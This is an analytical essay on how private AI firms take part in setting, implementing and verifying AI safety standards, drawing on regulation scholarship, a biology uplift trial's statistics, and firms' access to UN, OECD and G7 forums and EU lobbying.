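# The Role of Private AI Firms in Setting and Implementing Safety Standards

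## The steps from a safety goal to a checked safeguard

AI safety standards are the rules, technical documents and company procedures that govern how developers test AI systems for danger and what they must do about the dangers they find. Governments write some of these standards and private firms write others, but firms put most of them into practice because they build most of the systems. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, puts industry's share of the world's most notable AI models in 2024 at nearly 90 percent, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Much of the concern about safety centres on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which only a few companies have the money and computing power to build.

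Under a common division of work, government sets the goals and industry decides how to meet them. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe the "new governance" thinking behind this approach, in which the political process settles the outcome, such as a safe food supply, and government then uses industry's expertise and incentives to cut costs to reach it. This division assumes that goals can be separated from the means of meeting them. With AI that is harder than it sounds, and the difficulty becomes clear only when the process is divided into more than two steps.

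### Six steps and four kinds of actor

A safety rule passes through six steps. First, someone chooses the goal, which is the harm the rule must prevent. Second, someone sets the risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer must delay, halt or add a safeguard. These two steps make up goal-setting. The third step is the technical standard, a document that turns the general requirement into specific methods, measurements or procedures. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), such a document describes requirements, test methods and paperwork in a form that others can audit and reproduce. The fourth step is implementation, in which the firm puts the rule into practice through tests, safeguards and internal procedures. The fifth is verification, which checks whether the firm has done what the rule, or its own promise, requires. The sixth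 is enforcement, which attaches a consequence to failure, such as a fine or a ban on release.

Scholars of regulation divide the process differently. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, list rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication of compliance, and sanctions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, identify three building blocks: processes for setting standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. Both lists treat choosing which harm to address and how much risk to accept as part of rule making, which is convenient unless the rule-maker is also bound by the rules.

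Four kinds of actor share the six steps. Governments include legislatures, regulators and public testing institutes. Firms develop and sell the models. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European pair CEN and CENELEC, draft and adopt technical standards by an agreed procedure. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the European bodies as translators of legal provisions into concrete specifications. A third party is an auditor, evaluator or expert who belongs neither to the regulated firm nor to the government.

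### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Three broad arrangements differ in who takes each step. Under self-regulation, firms choose the goal and carry out the other steps themselves, alone or through an industry body. Under co-regulation, government sets or approves the goal, and private bodies fill in or apply the details. Under direct regulation, government takes every step except implementation. The table shows the pure form of each arrangement, but real systems mix the three.

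| Step | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Firms | Government | Government |
| Setting the risk threshold | Firms | Government, or a private body with its approval | Government |
| Writing the technical standard | Firms or their industry body | Standards body or industry body | Government |
| Implementation | Firms | Firms | Firms |
| Verification | Firms, or a third party they hire | Third party, private body or government | Government |
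| Enforcement | Reputation, contracts, pressure from peers | Government, or a private body under its supervision | Government |

Firms implement safeguards under every arrangement, so the implementation row reveals little about how much power each arrangement gives them. The other five rows show how that power differs.

The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) distinguished co-regulation from self-regulation. In co-regulation, a law "entrusts the attainment of the objectives defined by the legislative authority" to recognised parties, such as businesses, employers and unions, or non-governmental organisations. In self-regulation, the same parties may adopt common guidelines among and for themselves. The agreement ruled out both where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake, or where the rules had to apply uniformly in all member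 states. The digital-rights network EDRi objected that the proposal for its successor, the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2016), made no reference to non-legislative measures. The principle behind the 2003 exclusion, that some choices are too political to hand over however competent the recipient, is still worth testing.

Clark and Hadfield also distinguish self-regulation from public regulation by who decides the outcome. They do not count a system as self-regulation if private regulators do the daily work but government decides what that work must achieve. However, a binding law can still leave that decision to firms, depending on the method of regulation. Clark and Hadfield describe four methods. Prescriptive rules specify conduct, licensing requires permission in advance, and performance-based rules set a result but let the firm choose how to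 achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to assess its own risks and write its own plan for managing them, and penalise it for having no plan or for departing from it. The state may therefore punish a company under management-based rules for breaking a threshold that the company itself chose.

### One rule taken through all six steps

Suppose a legislature bars developers from releasing any model that materially helps a novice make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues' first example of a dangerous capability is helping a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and the leading developers' own safety frameworks already cover this danger.

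The legislature chose a goal that covers one harm and one kind of attacker, so the rule does not apply to trained virologists or state weapons programmes. People can make or dispute that choice without knowing how a language model works.

The word "materially" leaves open how much risk is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set a limit. A risk threshold states the tolerable likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation, for example, allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold states what the model must not be able to do. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, which is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying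 mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

Suppose N people a year attempt an attack, each would succeed without AI with probability p, and the model multiplies that probability by r. The model then adds N × p × (r − 1) successful attacks a year. With invented values of 100 attempts and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a model at a limit of r = 1.5 would add an average of one successful attack every twenty years, and a model at a limit of r = 3 would add one every five. The developer can try to estimate r but knows much less about N and p because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments hold the intelligence about the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors.

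The next step is to write the technical standard, which has to define "materially" through a test, a score and a margin. The test is an exercise that people perform with and without the model, the score is the result used to judge the model, and the margin is how far that score may rise before the rule blocks the release.

A real experiment shows how much hangs on these details. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet. The other could also use the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence, and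 assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The same trial yields several possible scores:

| Score | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
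| Success on a "typical" task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

These models would pass a rule that blocks release only if the trial shows a statistically significant rise in completed sequences, but they would fail one that applies the usual 5 percent significance test to cell culture among the regular attenders. They would also fail on the full sequence if the rule reversed the burden of proof and required data that exclude a doubling of success, because the interval runs up to 2.62. A rule based on partial progress would lead to yet another result, since the group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

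Hong and colleagues registered the full sequence as their main outcome in advance, which kept them from picking a convenient one later. They concluded that the models did not substantially raise completion but brought a modest benefit. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in the trial, so its numbers are a better guide to how scores behave than to the danger today.

Whether a model passes depends on the baseline as well as the score. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should be a world without AI or a world with the systems already on sale, and whether those include the company's own. If each developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, ten releases in a row can each pass by raising a novice's chances only 1.2-fold, but together they raise those chances about sixfold.

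So whoever picks the score, the baseline and the margin decides how much risk everyone else accepts, even if the legislature intended something different. The drafters of the standard do not always make these choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, expects the supporting European standards to focus on procedure and leave the hard value judgements in performance testing to the systems' providers, with enforcement agencies judging the result afterwards. In that case, an engineer writing a test plan would settle a question that the legislature and the standards committee both left open.

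Implementing a safety goal therefore involves setting smaller goals. In the example, the firm trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users ask and watches for misuse. It also decides how hard its testers should try to draw out dangerous knowledge, and a half-hearted attempt will make almost any model look safe. Someone must then verify the work by repeating the tests or examining the records, which requires access to the model and enough skill to notice a weak test.

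Anderljung and colleagues contrast enforcing standards through penalties after a breach with requiring the developer to hold a licence before release, and they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. A fine imposed after a biological attack comes too late for the victims, so this example is a natural candidate for a decision in advance. Few outsiders now have the power to make such a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, that no structure connects them, and that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot halt anything.

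### What firms know and what they stand to gain

The case for involving firms starts with what they know. A developer knows what its model can do, how people use it and which safeguards its engineers have already tried without success. A regulator that writes rules without this knowledge may target the wrong thing or require something that does not work. The developer also employs many of the people who understand the technology, and it controls access to the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for vulnerabilities, hardening the model against manipulation and monitoring use for illicit requests.

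A shortage of public resources also leads governments to rely on private firms. When Europe created a right to have certain results removed from search engines, it left the search engines to evaluate the claims. Clark and Hadfield report Google's 2016 estimate that its internal panels were evaluating close to 600 claims a day.

The argument from information shows that a regulator needs what the firm knows, but not that the firm should decide. Governments can obtain information in other ways, including the compulsory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection that Anderljung and colleagues discuss. How far those can replace the firm's own judgement depends on whether anyone in government can interpret the information.

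The argument against involving firms is that they have a conflict of interest. A loose rule spares a developer the longer testing, delayed releases and lost sales that a strict one would bring, while much of the harm from an accident or attack would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that waits may lose its market to one that does not. Koessler and colleagues identify two ways this incentive can distort risk assessment. Without a limit fixed in advance, a company can persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Fixing a limit gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. Their remedies include using outside assessors and dividing the estimate, so that separate people judge separate stages of a biological attack and no one person controls the total.

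Self-interest can lead a firm to support strict rules as well as weak ones. A large company may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals cannot afford, and Abbott and Snidal note that well-capitalised British industrialists supported early child-labour laws for that reason. A developer also has reason to prevent a serious accident, which could ruin its reputation. But the conflict of interest means that a firm's preferred rule can differ from the public's, and the firm's expertise makes the difference hard for others to see.

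Regulatory capture is the bending of policy towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. *Brainrot* (2026) adds the condition that regulation must turn away from the public interest. This condition is useful because a company that corrects a badly designed test has influenced policy without capturing it. Capture doesn't require bribery. Officials who learn about a subject mostly from the industry may come to share its view of what is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. The first two are also the main reasons for involving firms.

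### Why the balance shifts between steps

Abbott and Snidal argue that effective regulation requires expertise, operational capacity, independence from the regulated parties and representativeness, and that no single type of actor has all four. Firms are strong in expertise and capacity but weak in independence and representativeness. Governments know too little about business practice. Each step needs a different mix of these qualities, so an actor can be well suited to one step and badly suited to the next.

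Choosing the goal is the step that depends least on technical knowledge. Setting the threshold requires facts from both sides, but also judgments about how much to value a life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when evidence is limited. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the threshold, but add that companies were already doing so implicitly each time they chose to develop or deploy a system.

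Firms' expertise matters most in writing technical standards. Abbott and Snidal accept that firms, being close to production, are usually better placed than a central agency to develop product standards and keep them current. But they distinguish problems like plugs and sockets, where everyone gains from following the common standard and a firm that ignores it mostly hurts itself, from problems like pollution or labour conditions, where each firm gains by letting the others bear the cost. Choosing a file format for test results is a problem of the first kind, while setting the margin in a biological-weapon test is one of the second. A committee may draft standards for both in the same document.

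Only the firm can realistically implement a safeguard, since nobody else can retrain the model or rebuild its filters. Verification is better suited to an outsider. The firm still knows the most about the model, but its own claims are what need checking, and it can give an outsider access to the model without giving up control of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that some technical proofs of compliance mean little without a trusted outside verifier, and that pure self-regulation cannot supply one.

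Firms have the weakest claim to enforcement. A company can hold back its own model, but it has no authority over a competitor's. *Beyond Training* finds that where the industry regulates itself, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure, and that a developer that values an early release above all three can release its model anyway.

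## Where private actors have formal access to policy-making

If each step suits a different kind of actor, governments might involve firms more in implementing policy than in setting its goals. A common claim about global governance is that private actors do gain access to implementation more easily. The claim concerns formal access, meaning a right or opportunity under an organisation's own procedures to attend, speak, submit documents or help decide. Political scientists have collected enough data to test the claim for intergovernmental organisations.

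### Sixty years of access to international organisations

In *Explaining the transnational design of international organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) recorded the access rules of 298 bodies, such as councils, committees and courts, in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. The data therefore show differences within organisations as well as between them. The rules govern access for "transnational actors", a category that covers non-governmental organisations (NGOs), multinational corporations and philanthropic foundations.

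The researchers scored each access arrangement on four qualities. Range is the breadth of outsiders who may use it. Depth is how much they may do, from watching to taking an active part. Permanence is how lasting the access is, and codification is how firmly written rules secure it. The score for one arrangement is:

access = (range + depth) × permanence × codification

A body's score is the average of its arrangements' scores. One such arrangement is the consultative status that the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants to outside organisations under the UN Charter. It scores 2 for range, 3 for depth and 1 each for permanence and codification, which gives (2 + 3) × 1 × 1 = 5.

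Because range and depth are added, a body that admits few outsiders can make up for it by giving them generous rights. The total is then multiplied by permanence and codification, so a low score on either reduces the whole result. With a permanence score of 0.5, ECOSOC's arrangement would be worth 2.5. Because the scores of a body's arrangements are averaged, a body whose only arrangement is worth 5 falls to 3 if it adds a second one worth 1, even though more outsiders now have access.

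Access grew over the sixty years in every issue area, policy function and world region, but not evenly. Bodies that monitor and enforce were the most open, and those that make decisions were the least. Implementation was the second most open function in 2010, ahead of policy formulation (preparing proposals for others to adopt), though policy formulation had been more open between 1970 and 1990.

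The claim that private actors have more access to implementing policy than to setting goals is partly right. Goal-setting includes both drafting a proposal and adopting it, and states have guarded adoption most closely. They have guarded drafting less closely, and in 1980 private actors had more access to policy formulation than to implementation. That order had reversed by 2010 and could change again. The claim also leaves out monitoring and enforcement, where access was widest.

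Monitoring and implementation, the two functions most open to private actors, are imperfect precedents for AI safety. International organisations mostly monitor states, and an NGO that reports on a government's prisons is independent of that government. A frontier developer lacks that independence when it reports on its own model. The openness of monitoring bodies is therefore a precedent for involving third-party auditors and evaluators, but a poor one for letting developers check themselves. Implementation also differs, because an aid charity needs an international organisation's consent to help run its programme, whereas a developer needs no one's permission to apply a safety rule inside its own company.

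### Why governments open some doors

Tallberg and colleagues tested competing explanations of why some organisations are more open to outsiders than others. Three factors together explained most of the variation, both within and between organisations. The first is functional demand, as states admit outsiders whose knowledge or services they need. The second is democratic standards at home, as organisations with more democratic members are more open. The third is concern for national sovereignty, which leads states to keep outsiders away from the matters they most want to keep under their control.

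A rival explanation credits a new norm of participation, the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Tallberg and colleagues found that selection bias had led earlier research to overestimate the norm's general importance, since scholars who mainly study organisations known for their openness will keep finding it. Duncan Snidal, co-author of the work on transnational governance discussed above, responded similarly to the same team's book, *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013). He thought its biggest surprise was perhaps the "paradoxical centrality" of states, rather than civil society, in opening up these organisations.

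The three factors have conflicting implications for AI firms' access to policy-making. Demand for developers' knowledge is very high, but their models also matter for defence and intelligence, where sovereignty concerns are strongest. The findings suggest that governments will ask firms for information and advice but keep decisions for themselves, and that they will be more open to firms in a club of democracies than in a universal organisation.

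That expectation rests on data with three large gaps. The access scores pool corporations with NGOs, so a body that admits Greenpeace can score the same as one that admits an oil company. They also count only formal access, which leaves out cases where a firm persuades its own government before the meeting. The series ends in 2010, years before frontier models existed. In addition, the sample covers only intergovernmental organisations, so it excludes bodies such as ISO, where national standards bodies vote.

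### Firms and civil society enter by different doors

The first gap matters a good deal for AI because recent forums have treated companies and NGOs very differently. In June 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in a formal session of their summit at Evian. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that this was only the second time in the group's 52-year history that leaders had met private-sector representatives this way. The first was a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

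The executives proposed a common standards-setting framework through which governments would share certain oversight responsibilities with the companies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The commentary advised the leaders to accept, on condition that government and civil society joined the standards process and that the results were enforceable. These conditions suggest that the offer left out government and civil society as participants in that process and contained little on enforcement. The companies had access to the formulation of policy at the highest political level, before there was anything to implement.

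Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described a scene in which heads of state and technology executives sat at the table while the rest of the world looked on. She leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded and that also includes civil-society groups and academics. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* makes a related complaint that actors other than states and companies had little power to shape the agendas and outcomes of the international AI summits.

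An open call for comments drew a different mix of participants. When the UN consulted the public on AI governance in the first half of 2026, civil society sent the largest share of written submissions, as Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. This open procedure favoured NGOs, at least by number, whereas an invitation from leaders had favoured firms. These single episodes are no substitute for a dataset that scores firms and NGOs separately, but they show that a pooled measure of "private" access can hide opposite trends.

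### Speaking, drafting and deciding at the United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's main forum on the subject. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as an informal forum where governments, industry, civil society and scientists exchange practices and review evidence but do not negotiate agreements.

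Companies could attend the dialogue fairly easily. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the private sector among the eligible groups, subject to accreditation and registration, and notes that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Participants who wanted to speak had to apply separately. The United Nations asked states to put forward a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative, and asked other stakeholders for a senior representative. Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* names Microsoft president Brad Smith, Yossi Matias of Google Research and Syed Quiser Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys among the executives taking part. Finlay co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

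Counts of attendance at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance vary. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. By either count, few international meetings on AI have been as open.

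Companies could also send written submissions beforehand. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. These priorities run against the assumption that governments will press for safety and outsiders will dilute it. Many governments represent countries with no frontier developer and few data centres, and for them exclusion from the technology may be the more immediate danger.

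In its submission, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, selected safety and capacity-building among its four priorities, warned against overly prescriptive regulation, and suggested that the chairs' summaries include best practices and examples of successful adoption. It also wanted the summaries to track progress on adoption before the next meeting. Although CCIA had no vote, it was proposing what the forum should measure, a modest form of goal-setting.

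Business described its own role in similar terms in a joint statement that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) coordinated for the Dialogue. ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) presents inclusive adoption as the aim. AfICTA, an African technology-industry alliance, published the text, in which business offers expertise, infrastructure and implementation experience to "complement public policy objectives". This wording suggests that governments set policy and firms carry it out, but the next recommendation is for governments to develop and adopt policies on AI data "in collaboration with" the private sector, and another calls for market-driven standards.

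Diplomats remained responsible for the drafting. The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the process as led by member states. It is hard to trace how far the Co-Chairs drew on any particular submission. According to a Global Network Initiative event report, four discussion groups at a side event in Geneva all concluded that multilateral AI governance had created places to talk but had not delivered the promised transparency about how stakeholders' input shapes the outcome.

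No government or private participant voted on a risk threshold in Geneva. The format ruled out negotiation, and governments were far apart anyway. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also contained little about where governments might meet to keep AI from endangering peace or security. Access to the technology was a recurring theme. The Dialogue has not yet set a safety goal, so the firms' lack of a vote does not show that states reserved goal-setting for themselves.

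The UN keeps companies further away from its scientific advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the same resolution, supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). This protects the panel from the conflict of interest that a developer would bring. But the panel has no models of its own to examine, so it depends on what developers choose to publish or share.

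Executives have meanwhile gained access to a body with decision-making power. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 about the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity. In the same chamber, Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The Council chooses its outside speakers and need not invite them again, so this access would score low for permanence on the index. Even so, the executives were able to address the least open kind of body on the question of which harms matter most, while states kept the formal decision and the veto.

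### The OECD's standing seat for business

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, gives companies more permanent access that doesn't depend on applying to speak at a particular meeting. Business at OECD, an association of national business federations, has officially advised the organisation since 1962, and trade unions have a parallel committee. Business representatives present general positions and technical advice to the OECD's digital policy committee.

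Private actors' formal access to policy-making has extended to drafting. In 2018 the OECD convened more than 50 experts from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities to develop principles for trustworthy AI. Their proposals contributed to the recommendation that the OECD's member governments adopted in May 2019. Company experts therefore helped formulate goals, including safety and accountability, some years before most governments had any AI law to implement. Only governments could adopt the recommendation, which is not legally binding. The principles were also general enough that a company could endorse them without knowing what compliance would require.

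The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which combined with the OECD's AI programme in 2024, follows the same pattern. Its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and GPAI (2026) lists the participants as ministers and senior representatives of members, partners, institutional stakeholders and the expert community. The two co-chairs, government ministers from Singapore and South Korea, issued the statement after the meeting.

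| Forum | How firms take part | Who writes the outcome | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Accreditation, application to speak, written submissions | Two ambassadors as Co-Chairs | No one, since it does not negotiate |
| UN Security Council | Invitation | Member states | Member states |
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | Standing advisory body and seats in the expert group | OECD committees, using the experts' proposals | Member governments |
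| G7 summit at Evian, 2026 | Invitation to one formal session | Governments | Heads of state and government |

The contrast between the OECD and the UN is consistent with the finding that organisations with more democratic members are more open, but it could also have other explanations. The OECD is smaller, has worked with business for decades and deals mainly with economic policy, where less sovereignty is at stake. A comparison of two organisations is not enough to separate these causes. In both, helping to write a text is distinct from having the authority to adopt it, and the older data also show the sharpest division between these two roles.

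### An undefined role

Firms' access to these forums has grown faster than the rules on its purpose. The NYU Center on International Cooperation brief of July 2026, a contribution to the Dialogue, attributes this problem to three mistaken premises: that there is a single "private sector", that regulators can see what happens inside frontier development, and that existing forms of participation give overseers the transparency they need. The brief concludes that outcomes depend on who has capability, even though those with authority define the rules.

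The events of 2026 support the first criticism. The trade associations that wrote to the Dialogue emphasised adoption and flexible rules. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told the Hindustan Times that Altman and Amodei, whose companies build some of the most capable models, had by then called on governments to help set guardrails. A forum that reserves one seat for "industry" must choose between these positions or obscure the difference between them.

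The brief diagnoses the problem and leaves institutional design to a sequel. Camelli and de Mooij, colleagues of the brief's writers, had already run into the difficulty of design in January. They argued that technology companies should be included as active stakeholders, but warned that small states might find themselves negotiating with firms whose technical advantages turn into political influence. Their proposed framework for evaluating frontier models would contain shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, and they named the scientific panel and regulators as its co-developers. They did not list companies, so under this plan developers would take part in the discussion but would not write the thresholds.

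The sequel, the Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (September 2026), drew on a survey of 32 private-sector actors. A plurality of respondents thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The paper acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent the private sector as a whole, and a plurality may be less than half. The companies willing to answer questions about accountability may also be those least worried by it. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that businesses uniformly oppose binding rules.

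The paper proposes that firms take part in defined roles, report in a form that outsiders can assess, and accept accountability that the institution builds in from the start. Each role would specify in advance why a company is taking part, what information it must provide and how others will use its input. A developer could then be required to explain how its tests work without gaining a say in how much risk is acceptable. The biological-weapons example suggests that it would be hard to separate explaining the tests from influencing that decision.

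The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance. A text of this kind would give companies more reason to try to influence the second Dialogue than the first.

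## How firms influence goals without a formal vote

A company with no vote on a safety goal can still affect which dangers officials discuss, what officials know about them, who holds office and how everyone measures success. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines these channels in American AI policy through 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. The other 15 were with researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four of those were with Europeans. The interviewer showed participants a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most.

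| Channel | What firms do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems, remedies or measurements and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Release, select or withhold information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of engineers and chief executives | 7 |
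| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or offer benefits to officials | 4 |

A high count means that many interviewees thought a channel was important, but it doesn't show that the channel changed a policy. The list may also have suggested answers to interviewees. The researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews exclude the people who could best describe a lobbying campaign from the inside, or deny one. Interviews also cannot establish what Congress would have done if the companies had stayed silent.

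Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on what was in the public interest.

### How each channel works

Agenda-setting is the earliest form of influence and the one interviewees mentioned most often. They described companies telling policymakers that regulation would lose the United States an "AI arms race" with China, or drawing attention to text and image generation while military and police uses went undiscussed. Companies also propose their own remedies. Some interviewees thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, an early safety framework, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House that year had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and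 colleagues add that this need not be harmful. A legislature with no draft of its own may do well to start from a decent one written by a company, but it then adopts the company's view of which dangers to address.

Executives also argue publicly about how much risk is acceptable. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as believing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She also cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The two positions are compatible in principle, since any standard short of a ban accepts some harm. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable, and Altman holds no public office that would entitle him to set one for others.

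Direct lobbying is easier to observe because some of it leaves records. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, the 23 biggest spenders in the technology sector declare a combined €73 million a year, up 57.8 percent since 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The companies report these sums themselves, and the campaigners who compiled them suspect that some are too low and others implausibly high. Trade associations can also create an appearance of consensus that a single company can't. One interviewee called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it.

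Officials also depend on companies for expertise and data, and a company can exploit this without lying. Interviewees pointed to how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and to firms that publicised responsible uses of AI to suggest that rules were unnecessary. Industry funds some technically trained staff in Congress. One interviewee said that such expertise makes an office less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. This might be because the staff are biased towards industry or because they can recognise an unworkable bill.

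Officials sometimes create this dependence on firms themselves. While drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU held separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that some 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and never received the promised minutes. In the meetings open to them, these organisations submitted questions through an online tool, and other participants upvoted the questions.

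Firms also influence goals through research funding, though this works more slowly. Academics who study large models often need a company's computing power, so they tend to pick questions that interest the company. A firm can also give professorships, advisory posts and teaching relief to people who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. This influence is hard to police because each researcher may sincerely hold their views.

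Interviewees named donations and gifts as important in only four interviews, but the study's interviews took place only weeks after the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". The Wall Street Journal reported that in August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of campaign groups with more than $100 million. A repeat of the study would probably produce a higher count.

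Finally, firms can influence goals by choosing how to measure them. Wei and colleagues treat this as part of agenda-setting, and one of their interviewees complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. Such diversity is easy to count and improve. A regulator who adopts it as the measure replaces the broad goal of fairness with a narrow one that a company can meet without examining whom its system harms at work or in court.

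### Counting meetings and submissions

According to a widely repeated figure, 69 percent of European Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent were with NGOs. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, credits the figure to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. LobbyControl's own report takes the numbers from *Lobby contacts* (2026), an analysis by the German news outlet Table.Media. The analysis counted meetings held by members of Commissioners' private offices, known as cabinets, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026). Individual companies had 40 percent of these meetings and trade associations had 29 percent. The count covers every subject from farming to finance, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. One of Wei and colleagues'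 interviewees gave a figure specific to AI, saying that industry had 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI with senior Commission members in 2023.

The general pattern looks solid, since Euronews (2025) reported an earlier count with nearly the same shares, but it is recent. Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025) reports that NGOs had 2,747 meetings with the Commission between 2019 and 2024, 200 more than under the previous president, while meetings with business fell sharply. Von der Leyen led the Commission both then and in the more recent period, but her priority shifted from climate policy to competitiveness, and the mix of groups the Commission met changed too. Some of the access that campaigners treat as a cause of business-friendly policy may therefore be a result of it.

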